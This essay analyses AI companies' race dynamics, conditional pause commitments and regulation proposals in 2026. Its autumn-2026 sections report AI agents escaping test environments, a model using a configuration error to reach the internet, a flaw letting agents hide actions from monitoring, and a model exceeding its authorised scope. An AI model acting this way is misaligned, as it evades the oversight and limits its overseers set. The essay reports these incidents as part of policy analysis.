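Anthropic would therefore delay if it were well ahead or if all its close rivals were already careful. Neither promise covers the situation the objection describes, in which several companies are roughly level and one of them is careless. Anthropic also warned that it would often lack the information to tell which situation it was in. Under the old policy, a dangerous model required a pause, although a rival's conduct could excuse Anthropic from it, whereas the new policy requires a pause for such a model only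 if Anthropic's rivals are either far behind or careful.

Anthropic's argument for the change resembles the objection to the norm, but it concerns a company that pauses alone, whereas a norm would put pressure on all the companies. If OpenAI also slowed down, the developers who then led the field would be starting from a less advanced position.

### Karnofsky's defence and GovAI's assessment

Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, defended it in a personal post. He had never expected these policies to bring about a voluntary pause and wished the first one had not given that impression. He also thought the old thresholds were distorting Anthropic's judgement. If the company declared that a model had crossed one of the higher thresholds, it might have to stop work, so staff felt enormous pressure to find that the model had not. He didn't think their conclusions had been unreasonable so far.

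He also doubted that one company pausing alone would alarm anyone. Anthropic could no longer show that its models posed little risk of helping someone make a biological weapon, but after months of research, including a large laboratory trial, it could not show that the risk was high either. He expected the evidence on later dangers to be similarly inconclusive. A company that paused before it could convince others of the danger would look alarmist, and its rivals would find it easier to hire and raise money. Some of the companies close behind would welcome the pause as an opportunity. He added that a company leading a race is more credible when it proposes a draw.

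Williams and Freund disliked the new policy at first but came to accept it. They agreed that one company could not solve the problem alone, and they preferred candour to a promise that Anthropic would probably not have kept. But they thought a pause would have been a credible signal of danger and might have moved governments to act in a way that a worrying report would not. They feared that competitors would use the change as an excuse to weaken their own promises without publishing more in return. They also thought Anthropic should campaign harder for regulation if, as it claimed, only collective action could keep the risk low.

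The pressure Karnofsky described is a good reason not to let a company decide whether its own model has crossed the line, but a weaker reason to remove the consequences of crossing it. An outside body could have made that decision, although Anthropic says no well-established organisation is yet ready to review its risk reports regularly.

### Amodei's change of mind

Amodei wrote in January 2026 that stopping AI, or even slowing it substantially, was "fundamentally untenable", because he thought the recipe for powerful AI was too simple and authoritarian countries would carry on if democratic ones stopped. By September he argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that companies had to slow down, because AI had begun to speed up its own development and OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face. He feared that within six to 12 months a similar swarm of more capable agents might be able to take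 over much of the internet.

Amodei said he had seen little point in the pause that campaigners wanted in 2023, because nobody could say what to do with the extra time. He said that studying the models of that period to learn about dangerous AI was like experimenting on bacteria to learn about human psychology. He now calls current models "an almost endless gold mine of insight" and thinks an extra year or two of work on them could greatly reduce the danger. His plan has three steps: evaluators inside each company, common limits agreed among companies in democratic countries, and an attempt at agreement with authoritarian governments. Anthropic immediately committed to the first step.

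Amodei still described Anthropic as taking a "middle way" and was not proposing to stop training new models. He wrote that building too fast would be reckless, but that refusing to build would deprive people of the benefits or hand AI to authoritarian powers. According to Alberto in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, Altman, Musk and Hassabis all supported the plan, while President Trump rejected a slowdown, saying "whoever wins AI wins".

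Between them, the companies have given five main reasons for staying at the frontier. The reasons depend on different facts, and some are much better than others.

### Someone will build it anyway

The inevitability of AI justifies a company's staying at the frontier only if a system of about the same power would arrive at about the same time without that company. People who call AI inevitable often mean only the much weaker claim that somebody will build it eventually. If Amodei is right about the value of an extra year or two, a company that delayed superintelligence by two years would achieve a great deal, even if somebody else then built it.

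Today the stronger claim is fairly plausible for any one company. Several American companies are within months of one another, so if one stopped, the others would soon overtake it. The claim is far less plausible for all of them together, because Chinese developers learn so much from the American leaders. It was also less plausible in 2015, when very few organisations were seriously trying to build AGI. Google's laboratory carried on after Altman started his, and Hassabis's regret that AI left the laboratory too soon suggests that competition hurried its release.

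Believing that nobody can stop AI can also help make it true. In the vaccine-donation experiment, people traded more when they expected others to trade. Similarly, a laboratory that announces this belief gives its rivals reason to expect others to carry on, and so to carry on themselves.

In *Let's think about slowing down AI* (2022), Katja Grace complained that people who feared AI had hardly considered slowing it down. Grace, who founded AI Impacts, a project that studies the future of AI, noticed that her colleagues were enthusiastic about making an enormous effort when the problem was making AI safe, but gave up when the problem was slowing it down. She saw no obvious reason to think that slowing AI down was harder than designing a safe machine capable of taking over the world before anyone built a dangerous one.

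### Safety research needs frontier models

Safety research justifies a company's staying at the frontier only if important safety problems can't be studied in less capable models, researchers have to work for a company that builds the most capable ones to study them, and what they learn does more good than the company does harm by speeding up the race.

The first requirement is partly met. Researchers could not have used the chatbots of 2022 to study how a large group of agents conspires to cheat on a test, and Amodei makes the same point with his comparison to bacteria. But if current models can teach researchers as much as his gold mine comparison suggests, a company could learn from them for years without advancing the frontier, which weakens the case for building anything more powerful. Anthropic could answer that some dangers will appear only in stronger systems, as it argued in *Core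 Views*. That would justify a cautious next step once researchers had learnt most of what they could from existing models, but not an effort to stay level with the fastest competitor.

Outsiders can do some of this work too. METR investigated the Hugging Face attack without building a frontier model, and FAR.AI and Gray Swan found differences between companies' safeguards. But some research needs access to a model's weights and training, which outsiders rarely get. Under Amodei's plan, outside evaluators would get more of this access, similar to an employee's, and safety research would depend less on careful people running a frontier company.

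This is a good reason for safety researchers to have access to frontier models and a reasonable one for a careful company to stay fairly close to the frontier, but it is a weak reason for a company to try to lead.

### Other companies copy good practice

Amodei calls this a "race to the top", in which one company shows that a precaution is affordable and its competitors adopt it to avoid looking careless. This justifies staying at the frontier only if competitors copy precautions that matter, and copy them because a company at the frontier adopted them first.

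Other companies have clearly copied some of what Anthropic does. In announcing its new policy, Anthropic (2026) noted that OpenAI and Google DeepMind had adopted broadly similar policies within months of its first one. Some companies had also built filters, much like Anthropic's, against requests for help with biological weapons. Williams and Freund counted 11 other companies with similar policies by early 2026.

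Anthropic may not deserve all the credit. Karnofsky had developed the idea with METR, a non-profit that sells no models. The British government asked leading companies to publish their safety policies before its AI summit in November 2023, six months before the Seoul commitments. Still, the idea probably looked more practical once a serious competitor had adopted it.

The grades in the AI Safety Index and the weakened promises to pause also suggest that companies copied the practice of writing a policy much more readily than they accepted costly limits. Anthropic did not start all of the weakening, since OpenAI had already allowed itself in 2025 to relax its requirements if a rival released a dangerous system without comparable safeguards. But if a company's precautions influence others, dropping one can influence them too.

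This reason has the best evidence of the five when the precaution requires little sacrifice. But the evidence so far is against it for precautions that would make a company fall behind its competitors.

### A voice in policy

This reason for staying in the race holds only if the company has more influence on governments than it would after leaving, and uses that influence to reduce the danger.

Anthropic points to laws in California and New York, and to the European Union's code of practice, which draw on the principles behind its policy and others like it. Karnofsky suggests that lawmakers care a great deal about whether a safety measure is feasible, so they are much readier to require something that companies already do. A frontier company can prove that a measure is feasible, which a campaigner cannot do by argument alone. Lawmakers' reliance on such proof also limits the benefit, because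 they end up requiring only what companies have been willing to try.

Frontier companies have had much less success on harder questions. Anthropic admitted in February that discussion of safety had made little progress in the federal government, and Trump dismissed Amodei's plan in September, although he soon published a voluntary accord on company safeguards. People outside the companies can also be heard, as Jacob Coxon was when he got senators' attention after resigning. He was worth listening to partly because he had worked at the frontier, but he did not have to stay there to be heard.

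Being in the industry therefore seems to help a company shape rules about testing and disclosure, but it has not yet helped anyone get a binding limit on how fast companies advance.

### Keeping authoritarian states from leading

Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reported that American companies and policymakers feared China would take the lead if the United States slowed down alone. Amodei takes this fear seriously in his plan. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development* reported that he wanted any slowdown to come with restrictions on chip exports to China and stronger protection against the theft and copying of American models.

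The argument is stronger for a country than for a company. If Anthropic left, OpenAI and Google would still be ahead of every Chinese developer. The lead would pass to China only if nearly all the American companies stopped, and even then not at once. A company worried mainly about China could slow down considerably, as long as another American company stayed ahead of the Chinese developers.

The argument for staying ahead of China also assumes that a Chinese lead would be more dangerous than the race to prevent it. Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, accepts that America cannot simply stop while China continues, but finds the danger of a Chinese lead "more asserted than demonstrated". He asks how a small advantage in AI models would become military domination, when factories, energy, alliances and much else also matter. He also sees no reason to assume that America would still control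 an AI powerful enough to make all of those irrelevant. Grace (2023), in *Moving Too Fast on AI Could Be Terrible for Humanity*, similarly argues that, unlike in an ordinary arms race, the winner might be the AI rather than either side.

Amodei could reply that careful development in a democracy avoids both misuse by a dictatorship and loss of control. That depends on companies in democracies being much less likely to lose control, and their accidents in 2026 make it harder to be confident of this. Someone who fears misuse by a dictatorship more has a good reason to want America to lead, but the argument is weak for someone who fears loss of control more. In either case, it does not show that a particular company is needed.

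### One more competitor

Altman and Musk helped found OpenAI because they did not trust Google. Amodei left OpenAI to found a more careful laboratory, and Musk later founded xAI because he disliked what OpenAI had become. Each laboratory was founded partly to correct the faults its founders saw in an earlier one, and together they turned a field with one leader into one with many competitors.

Suppose, in the worked example, that one careful developer with a 5% chance of losing control and two reckless ones with a 20% chance each are already at work. On the same assumptions as before, the risk of catastrophe within ten years is 12.3%. If a second careful developer joins, the risk falls to 11.25%, because the newcomer might finish first. But a newcomer also makes it more likely that somebody finishes at all, so it lowers the total risk only if its own chance of losing control is below about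 9.8%, which is about a third lower than the 15% average for the three existing developers.

Even a very careful newcomer can do harm by making the others hurry. If its arrival raised every developer's chance of losing control by just a tenth, for example from 20% to 22%, the risk would return to about 12.4%, erasing the benefit. Amodei (2026) partly concedes the point in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, admitting that being ahead accelerates the field. Grace tried simple models of a two-party race and found that whether the worried party should speed up or slow down depended on assumptions that nobody could settle.

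Anthropic's founders may have been wrong to start another race, but it could still be right for the company to stay at the frontier. Its competitors have learnt from it, hired more staff and raised more money, and would not slow to their earlier pace if it closed. This is a reasonable argument for keeping an existing company open, but it does not support founding a new one.

### Who gets to be the careful one

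These founders each expected to be more careful than their rivals, and they can't all have been right. Founders who mean well know their own intentions but see only what their rivals do, so they will tend to overestimate how much safer they are.

Some companies' claims are weaker than others, and outsiders can judge them by comparing the companies' safeguards and what each has given up. Anthropic does best on most of these comparisons. The same evidence would also show that the replacement argument does not apply to the weaker companies. If xAI left, for example, the field's average level of care would rise. A company that uses this argument should therefore have to show that independent testers rate it well above its competitors, and most could not.

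### A convenient conclusion

All five reasons lead a company to do what will also make it rich. Dave Karpf, who studies technology and politics at George Washington University, pressed this point against Amodei in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026). Karpf believes that Amodei is sincere and agrees with him about the race to the bottom, but thinks Amodei's concern comes second to his commercial ambitions. When Anthropic called for a slower race, it was winning and was preparing to sell shares to the public. Karpf wrote in *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026) that Amodei was very concerned, but not enough to delay the sale, which went ahead in November.

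Karpf argued that each of Amodei's proposals would benefit Anthropic, and that the company could revise them whenever they got in its way. He had particular doubts about the evaluators, because a company that invites them in can also ask them to leave, whereas bank supervisors have power because the government sends them and can impose large fines. He also expected that evaluators who earned a fraction of what the engineers beside them did would soon apply for jobs at Anthropic, and that the money to match the engineers' pay would come from people with a stake in the company. He compared the arrangement to Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that failed to stop the fraud at its client Enron.

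Much of this criticism supports Amodei's own request that governments make evaluators compulsory, and it applies more strongly to the voluntary version. Having a motive to believe something does not make it false, and safety research at the frontier is very expensive. Anthropic also gave up a Pentagon contract and part of its lead, which shows that it will accept some losses for its principles. But it stayed at the frontier throughout, so those losses don't show that it would leave if its own arguments implied that it should.

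People outside the companies also have money at stake. Axios reported that roughly 40% of the American stock market and about a third of the country's wealth were tied to hopes for AI. A company that stopped would disappoint its investors, and many other people with pensions and savings in the same shares would have reason to want the decision reversed.

### What would make a company stop

Someone who stays in a dangerous business to make it safer should be able to describe what failure would look like. Anthropic once partly did this, in the pessimistic scenario of *Core Views* and the thresholds of its earlier policies, but its promises to delay now depend on what its rivals do. Amodei wrote in November that the company would stop if it concluded that nobody could build AI safely, but that leaves open what would convince him. Mowshowitz (2026) complained in *On Dario's Second Pacing the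 Frontier Essay* that Amodei asserts, with little argument, that AI will go well if everyone does their job.

In Amodei's defence, his public change of mind about slowing down shows that evidence can make him more cautious, though not yet more inclined to leave the frontier.

Karnofsky replies that a company cannot foresee the circumstances well enough to bind itself, because whether a lone pause would help depends on the politics of the moment and on how convincing the evidence is to others. He thinks such a pause could one day be right and has written a document describing when, but as of February 2026 he had not published it. Without a published document of that kind, outsiders cannot tell a company that is waiting for the right moment to stop from one that will always find a reason to continue.

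## Restraint that depends on what rivals do

A company that will not stop frontier development alone can still promise to stop if its rivals do. In principle, this conditional commitment lets a careful company support a halt without first giving up its place to a careless one.

### Five laboratories

Suppose five laboratories, A to E, would each stop frontier development once a certain number of the others had stopped. A would stop whatever the others did, so its threshold is 0. B's threshold is 1, C's is 2, D's is 3 and E's is 4. A stops first, which leads B to stop, then C, D and E in turn.

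If B's threshold rises from 1 to 2 and the others stay the same, only A stops, leaving the frontier to the other four. B and C would each stop only after seeing two laboratories stop, and they see only one.

The sociologist Mark Granovetter described this effect in 1978, using a crowd of 100 people who would each join a riot once a certain number of others, their threshold, had joined. If the thresholds run from 0 to 99, everybody riots. If the person with a threshold of 1 has a threshold of 2 instead, one person riots alone, though the two crowds are almost identical. Similarly, if one laboratory stopped and nobody followed, the others may look determined to carry on even when they are close to stopping. In the example, B would have stopped if just one more laboratory had, and the rest would have followed B.

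Whether A's departure does harm depends on how careful A is. Suppose the laboratories stop one by one, starting with the most careful, and that A has a 5% chance of losing control of a superintelligence, B 10%, C 15%, D 20% and E 25%. As in the earlier worked example, all five are equally likely to be first, there is a 90% chance that at least one finishes within ten years, and those that stay keep working at the same pace.

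| Who has stopped | Chance that anyone builds it | Average chance of losing control | Risk of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 90% | 15% | 13.5% |
| A | 84% | 17.5% | 14.7% |
| A and B | 75% | 20% | 15.0% |
| A, B and C | 60% | 22.5% | 13.5% |
| A, B, C and D | 37% | 25% | 9.2% |
| All five | 0% | None left | 0% |

The risk rises when A stops and again when B does. It returns to its original level when C stops, and falls well below that only when D does. Adverse selection is therefore a danger if a norm persuades only one or two of these laboratories, but a norm that persuaded four would greatly reduce the risk. As in the earlier example, though, the figures cover only ten years, and the delay helps in the longer run only if safety improves in the meantime.

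Careful laboratories may have high thresholds. A company that fears a reckless rival would take its place has good reason to wait for others to hold back first. Anthropic has the best safety grade, but its current policy promises a delay only when its rivals are far behind or careful themselves. If all five laboratories had a threshold of 4, each would wait for the other four, so none would hold back and there would be no adverse selection.

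Yet those five laboratories would all be willing to stop on the same day, because each would see the other four stopping. The same is true of the group in which only A stopped. They fail to stop together because they act one at a time. An agreement that takes effect once enough of them have signed would solve this, and a laboratory would give up nothing by signing early.

An agreement is easier to block when it needs more signatures to take effect. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 takes effect only when 44 named states have ratified it, and a quarter of a century later it still had not taken effect. An agreement among laboratories that required every laboratory to sign would let the most reckless one block it, but an agreement that required only four out of five could go ahead without that laboratory.

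Under *Coordinated Pausing*, a proposal from GovAI, a developer whose model failed tests for dangerous capabilities would pause certain work. Other developers would hear of it and pause related work too. They would all resume once they had met agreed safety thresholds. In the simplest version, only public pressure would hold developers to the plan, so the plan would rely on a norm.

### What a norm could do to thresholds

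In the example where only A stops, campaigners need to lower B's threshold by just one. They would do better to focus on the laboratory nearly willing to stop than on the most reckless one, which may never care what they think.

A laboratory's threshold for stopping depends on what it expects to lose by stopping early and what it expects to suffer by carrying on. Recruitment affects both. When new recruits chose Anthropic because of a responsible practice, Amodei tells them to say so to the companies they turned down. He writes that those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice once a few candidates have done this. Mowshowitz likes the idea but suspects that some candidates name the practice because they want to fit in at Anthropic. Even so, if good researchers preferred companies that had promised to stop when others did, those companies would lose less by making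 the promise.

Disapproval could also become harder to bear as more laboratories stopped. When five companies are training larger models, each can defend itself by citing the other four, but the last one to continue loses that defense. Expectations matter too, as they did in the vaccine-donation experiment, so a public promise to stop might make rivals more willing to promise the same.

A badly aimed norm could instead raise companies' thresholds, so that they wait for more rivals to stop first. If critics shunned a laboratory just as much after it made a conditional promise to stop, it would gain nothing by making one. And if the employees most willing to stop resigned, the people left would want to see more rivals stop before their company did. This adverse selection inside each company could prevent the industry from stopping together.

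Laboratories can match a rival's pause only if they can tell that it has begun. As Tech Trenches points out, nobody outside Anthropic saw the original date for its next training run or will see the day the run starts. A rival that had promised to match the delay could not tell whether to begin its own. Independent evaluators inside each company could confirm that a pause had started, if they were free to tell the other companies.

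### One clause that spreads laxity and one that spreads restraint

OpenAI revised its Preparedness Framework, its rules for handling dangerous capabilities, in April 2025. The new version lets the company adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI said it would first confirm that the danger had changed. It would also announce the adjustment, check that the change did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its safeguards stronger than the other developer's.

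The last condition does little to stop a general decline in safeguards. Suppose that three companies' safeguards rate 8 out of 10 and a fourth company releases a dangerous system with safeguards that rate 3. If the first three all had such a clause, they could drop to 4 and still truthfully say they were more careful than the fourth. The check on overall risk might not prevent this, because each company could argue that it was adding little to a danger that already existed.

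In September 2025 Michaël Trazzi, a former AI safety researcher, went on hunger strike outside Google DeepMind's London office. He wanted the company to say publicly that it would stop developing frontier models if the other major AI companies did the same.

Both clauses make a company's conduct depend on its rivals'. Under OpenAI's clause, one careless release can lead every other company to loosen its safeguards. Trazzi's clause can spread restraint from one company to others, but the pause happens only if all the others join, so a single refusal blocks it. Loosening is therefore easier to trigger than pausing, and an industry that adopted both clauses in these forms would gradually become less careful. Companies could correct this by promising to pause when most of their close rivals do, and to keep their safeguards however careless the worst rival is.

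Anthropic has come close to the promise Trazzi wanted. According to Fudan University's *Why is Anthropic Calling for a Pause in Frontier Model R&D?* (2026), the company called on the major laboratories in a report on 4 June 2026 to slow down or temporarily pause frontier research, only days after it had reportedly filed for its share sale. Tech Trenches described Anthropic's pledge as applying only if every rival did the same, and called it "a pledge that never has to be kept". That criticism is fair when the threshold includes everybody. Still, if all the leading companies made such a pledge, none could claim that the others were unwilling, and they would only have to agree on a date and a way to check compliance.

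### Who held back in autumn 2026

OpenAI stopped training its most capable models in September after a research model used a configuration error to gain limited access to the internet. It then had teams of AI agents try to break out of its test environments. The agents escaped, moved between systems and reached the internet through previously unknown flaws, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. OpenAI fixed the flaws and resumed training on 1 October, 11 days after stopping.

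The pause therefore improved security, though outsiders could not confirm all of the improvements. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reported that METR and Redwood Research, another safety organisation, had separately found a flaw that agents could have used to hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. OpenAI said it had patched every such flaw affecting its production safeguards, but the two organisations had not verified this.

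OpenAI also shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. The Wall Street Journal reported on 28 September that the model had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests. But by 18 November OpenAI had released the model's successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, so customers waited only weeks for a better model.

On 30 November Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to allow time to protect the model's weights from theft and improve its alignment. Daily Sabah's *Anthropic delays next AI model by at least 6 weeks* reported that no specific incident had prompted the delay and that Anthropic would extend it if progress by January was not good enough. Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic Delays New AI Model Training To Boost Safety and Security* reported that Anthropic was also moving more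 than 100 additional people into safety and security work and said it had fixed over 18,000 internal security problems.

Amodei called a six-week delay "very substantial in a race" because the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Lifland, whose AI Futures Project models how quickly AI might advance, estimated that the delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two or three days. Anthropic did not stop its other research, which accounts for much of its progress. Lifland thinks the project's model slightly underestimates the effect.

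A company that delays one training run could lose much of its lead over competitors while hardly delaying the danger. It would then bear most of the burden of a real slowdown, and the world would get very little of the benefit. That possibility is awkward for anyone who hopes that companies will restrain themselves.

Delaying does not seem to have hurt Anthropic much so far. Its share prospectus, filed on 26 October, had already disclosed a delay of more than a month, according to Tech Trenches, and investors still bought $81 billion of its shares in November. WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* reported that the shares closed 15.9% higher on the day of Amodei's announcement. Index funds had to buy that day, so the rise is not evidence that investors reward caution. But investors did not punish it either, though Karnofsky had feared that a company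 pausing alone would make it easier for its rivals to raise money.

### What rivals did meanwhile

No developer visibly slowed down to match another's pause. Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September, during OpenAI's pause, and Claude Fable 5.2 on 9 November, while its own next training run was on hold. Google announced its latest model on 18 November (Kavukcuoglu, *Introducing Gemini 4 Neon*, 2026). It was the company's fourth in seven weeks, according to Artificial Analysis' *Google continues to accelerate its release cadence with Gemini 4 Neon* (2026).

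Google hurried while the two companies that had held back lost time, which looks like the behaviour the objection predicts. But Neon scored only one point more than Google's previous model on the Artificial Analysis index, and its main improvement was a lower price. The two companies that had held back still had the two best models, GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2, and Neon ranked third.

These episodes are weak evidence of what would happen if a careful developer left for good. Companies had made the decisions behind their October and November models months earlier, so Google could not have built Neon in response to an 11-day pause in September. Rivals also knew that OpenAI meant to resume. A company that expects a competitor back within weeks has no reason to hire its researchers, court its customers or change its own plans for safety testing, but it might do all three if the departure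 were permanent.

Nobody tested a conditional commitment either. OpenAI stopped because of its own accident, and neither company asked its rivals to stop at the same time as a condition of continuing. Meanwhile, Anthropic was getting faster in other ways. WPXI reported that METR estimated the company was improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, largely because AI was helping with the work.

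A better test would be a pause longer than the leading company's lead over its rivals, with a date announced in advance and independent evidence of how rivals used their chips and staff during the pause. If Google, Meta or xAI postponed a training run in early 2027 and cited Anthropic's delay as a reason, that would be some evidence that restraint can spread. So far, the events of the autumn show that a leading company can stop some of its work for a few weeks without losing its place.

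### The proposals of 30 November

Amodei argued for a law in the essay that announced the delay. According to Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera*, he thinks self-regulation is insufficient because one company that did not comply could endanger the public. A law would address adverse selection directly, at least within one country, because careless companies would have to obey it too.

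He proposed five principles for such a law, which would apply only to frontier companies:

1. Companies would assess the risks each time they began to train a new frontier model or use one internally, and would report serious incidents.
2. Government agencies or licensed testers would examine the models, and regulators could block a release, a training run or internal use.
3. Every company would give outside evaluators roughly the access of an employee.
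4. Companies would wait, at first for 60 to 90 days, before using a significantly more capable model to improve its successors. Safety work would be exempt.
5. Regulators would block models that passed certain capability thresholds unless safety had improved to match. Amodei did not say where the thresholds should be.

The fourth principle is meant to prevent AI systems from building their own successors without human involvement. Anthropic has begun a voluntary version with a 14-day wait. Lifland estimates that this would postpone the full automation of AI research by about two weeks if Anthropic kept to it throughout the period of rapid progress. A legal wait of 60 to 90 days would postpone it by about two months, and the automation of nearly all office work by three and a half to five months. These estimates are medians with wide uncertainty, and they rest on the generous assumptions that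 the wait starts in January 2027 and applies to every improvement in a model. On these figures, even Anthropic's short wait would postpone automation by several times as much as the six-week delay that made the headlines.

The same day, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman published OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. They proposed limits on how far AI should exceed human intelligence. These limits could rise as safety methods and people's own abilities improved. Developers would also have to demonstrate adequate safeguards before passing each capability threshold. At the first, they would mainly have to show that people could still monitor what the model was doing.

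Altman and Brockman want shared standards so that companies do not fall behind for being cautious. They said OpenAI's September pause had come "at a real competitive cost", and complained that the company often had to make safety decisions without knowing whether other laboratories applied comparable standards. That uncertainty makes it hard to keep commitments that depend on what rivals do.

As a first step, OpenAI published how its models' perplexity had changed over time. Perplexity measures how uncertain a model is when it predicts text, so lower is better. A model with a perplexity of 10 is on average as unsure of the next word as if it were choosing among ten equally likely words. OpenAI calls perplexity the "closest approximation of model IQ" and would use it alongside other tests.

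Perplexity has weaknesses as a shared limit. It depends on which text the model has to predict, and companies divide text into units differently, so they would have to agree on a common method. More seriously, reinforcement learning can make a model much better at programming or mathematics without lowering its perplexity. A limit based mainly on perplexity would therefore encourage companies to devote even more computing power to reinforcement learning, and the other tests would have to measure the improvements that perplexity misses.

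### The charge of regulatory capture

Regulatory capture happens when an industry gets rules written for its own benefit, usually at the expense of smaller competitors or customers. Since at least October 2025, David Sacks, who chairs the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology, has accused Anthropic of seeking it. Semafor's technology editor reported the accusation in *White House feud with Anthropic reveals broader AI safety concerns* (Albergotti, 2025), but judged from long experience of corporate spin that Anthropic's leaders were not faking their fears.

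Sacks renewed his criticism on 13 September 2026, after Amodei's first essay on pacing. Townhall's *David Sacks Just Called Big AI’s Bluff* (2026) printed his post, in which he told Amodei and Altman to "go ahead" and slow down. He argued that their two companies were the frontier, so they needed neither a regulator's permission nor an antitrust exemption. If they refused to slow down without the rules they wanted, he would take it as a bid for regulatory capture. According to Hallas (2026), in *David Sacks paints AI panic as political ploy for major players*, he also suggested that Jacob Coxon's resignation had been "orchestrated". Coxon gave up his Anthropic shares by leaving when he did, which makes this suggestion harder to believe.

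Sacks was right that a company can slow down without permission, as Anthropic and OpenAI have since shown. Altman had said that OpenAI could act on safety without waiting for legislation or an antitrust exemption, according to the Los Angeles Times' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026). But Sacks's argument assumes that no other company could soon take the lead. Google is in third place and releases a new model every couple of weeks. Anthropic and OpenAI could probably stop together for a few months, but would then have to persuade Google to stop too or see it pass them. An agreement between competitors to limit their progress could also raise antitrust questions.

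*Dario Amodei's AI Cartel*, in The American Conservative, argued that expensive rules would stifle new companies that could not afford to comply. It also noted that Anthropic is paying the consulting firm Accenture $1 billion over five years to evaluate it, which gives more reason for Karpf's doubts about how independent such evaluators would be.

Amodei's November proposals address some of these charges. Smaller companies would be exempt, and Mowshowitz quotes him as saying that complying with the law should not protect a company from lawsuits. Sacks had accused the companies of wanting a regulator's approval to replace legal liability. Amodei also wants federal law to set a minimum that states could exceed, whereas a company trying to escape regulation would usually prefer a single weak national rule.

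Regulatory capture would not necessarily make AI more dangerous. If costly rules kept newcomers out and protected Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, the three companies with the best safety grades, they would favor the more careful developers, the reverse of adverse selection. Customers might pay more and have less choice. The greater danger is that the leading companies would support only rules they already met. The law would then give them a good reputation without slowing anyone down.

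### Beyond one country

Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026) reported criticism from people who wanted much more than Amodei had proposed. Representative Greg Casar told him that "blog posts are nice" but laws were better, and renewed his call for a ban on AI too powerful for people to control.

The AI Futures Project objected that even a good American law would not be enough, because America's lead over China is too short. Lifland proposes that the United States pause AI research and development as soon as possible, to buy time and to show China that it is serious, and then try very hard to negotiate an international slowdown. If China's leaders proved determined to race regardless, the United States would resume as slowly as it could without losing.

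Under a conditional commitment between countries, the United States would pause frontier AI development first and resume before China overtook it. This would limit the harm if the attempt failed, and it would keep the two countries from each waiting for the other to stop. But each government, like each laboratory, would have to be able to see what its rival was building, and governments can hide a project more easily than companies can.

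Lifland and his colleagues see some value in domestic rules. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* suggested that starting with them might be good, although the group's plan puts international agreement first. They would rather limit the computing power that companies use for AI research than let regulators judge whether each model is safe enough. Lifland thinks the science of assessing such risks is so immature that regulators would have to make contested judgements about which models to block, though he would still rather have regulators decide than the companies.

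### Whether the advocates of law would still be there

Much of the pressure for binding rules in 2026 came from people who had stayed in the industry. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* argued that transparency laws were no longer enough and that governments had to do more. According to Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the employees' July letter. Coxon helped from outside, but senators and executives listened to him when many of his former colleagues shared his worries and could say so to their employers.

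If a norm had already driven Anthropic and the most worried people at OpenAI out of frontier work, legislators would have heard mostly from companies that opposed strict rules. Former employees could have contradicted those companies, but their knowledge would soon have been out of date. They also could not have tried a 14-day wait or a team of resident evaluators to show that it was practical.

Disapproval also gives companies a reason to support a law. A company that slows down to satisfy its staff or the public loses ground to rivals that don't, and a law would slow those rivals too. Altman and Brockman follow this reasoning closely in their statement. A norm could therefore lead careful companies to advocate regulation well before it made them leave the field.

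How much losing these advocates would matter depends on which law people want. Campaigners for a slowdown would lose an ally if Amodei left the industry, but he still considers a pause neither feasible nor desirable, so supporters of Casar's ban would face one less opponent. People who think only a ban would be safe therefore have less reason to keep careful companies at the frontier.

The law may also take a long time to pass. Democrats will control both houses of Congress from January 2027 (Parekh 2026), but President Trump opposes a slowdown, and overriding his veto would take two thirds of both houses. Unless an accident or public anger changes his mind, federal limits on the pace of AI may have to wait until 2029. That would leave more than two years in which a norm condemning all frontier developers equally could drive out the careful ones. If the norm instead spared companies that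 campaigned for binding limits and publicly promised to stop when most of their rivals did, those companies would have less reason to leave before the law passed.
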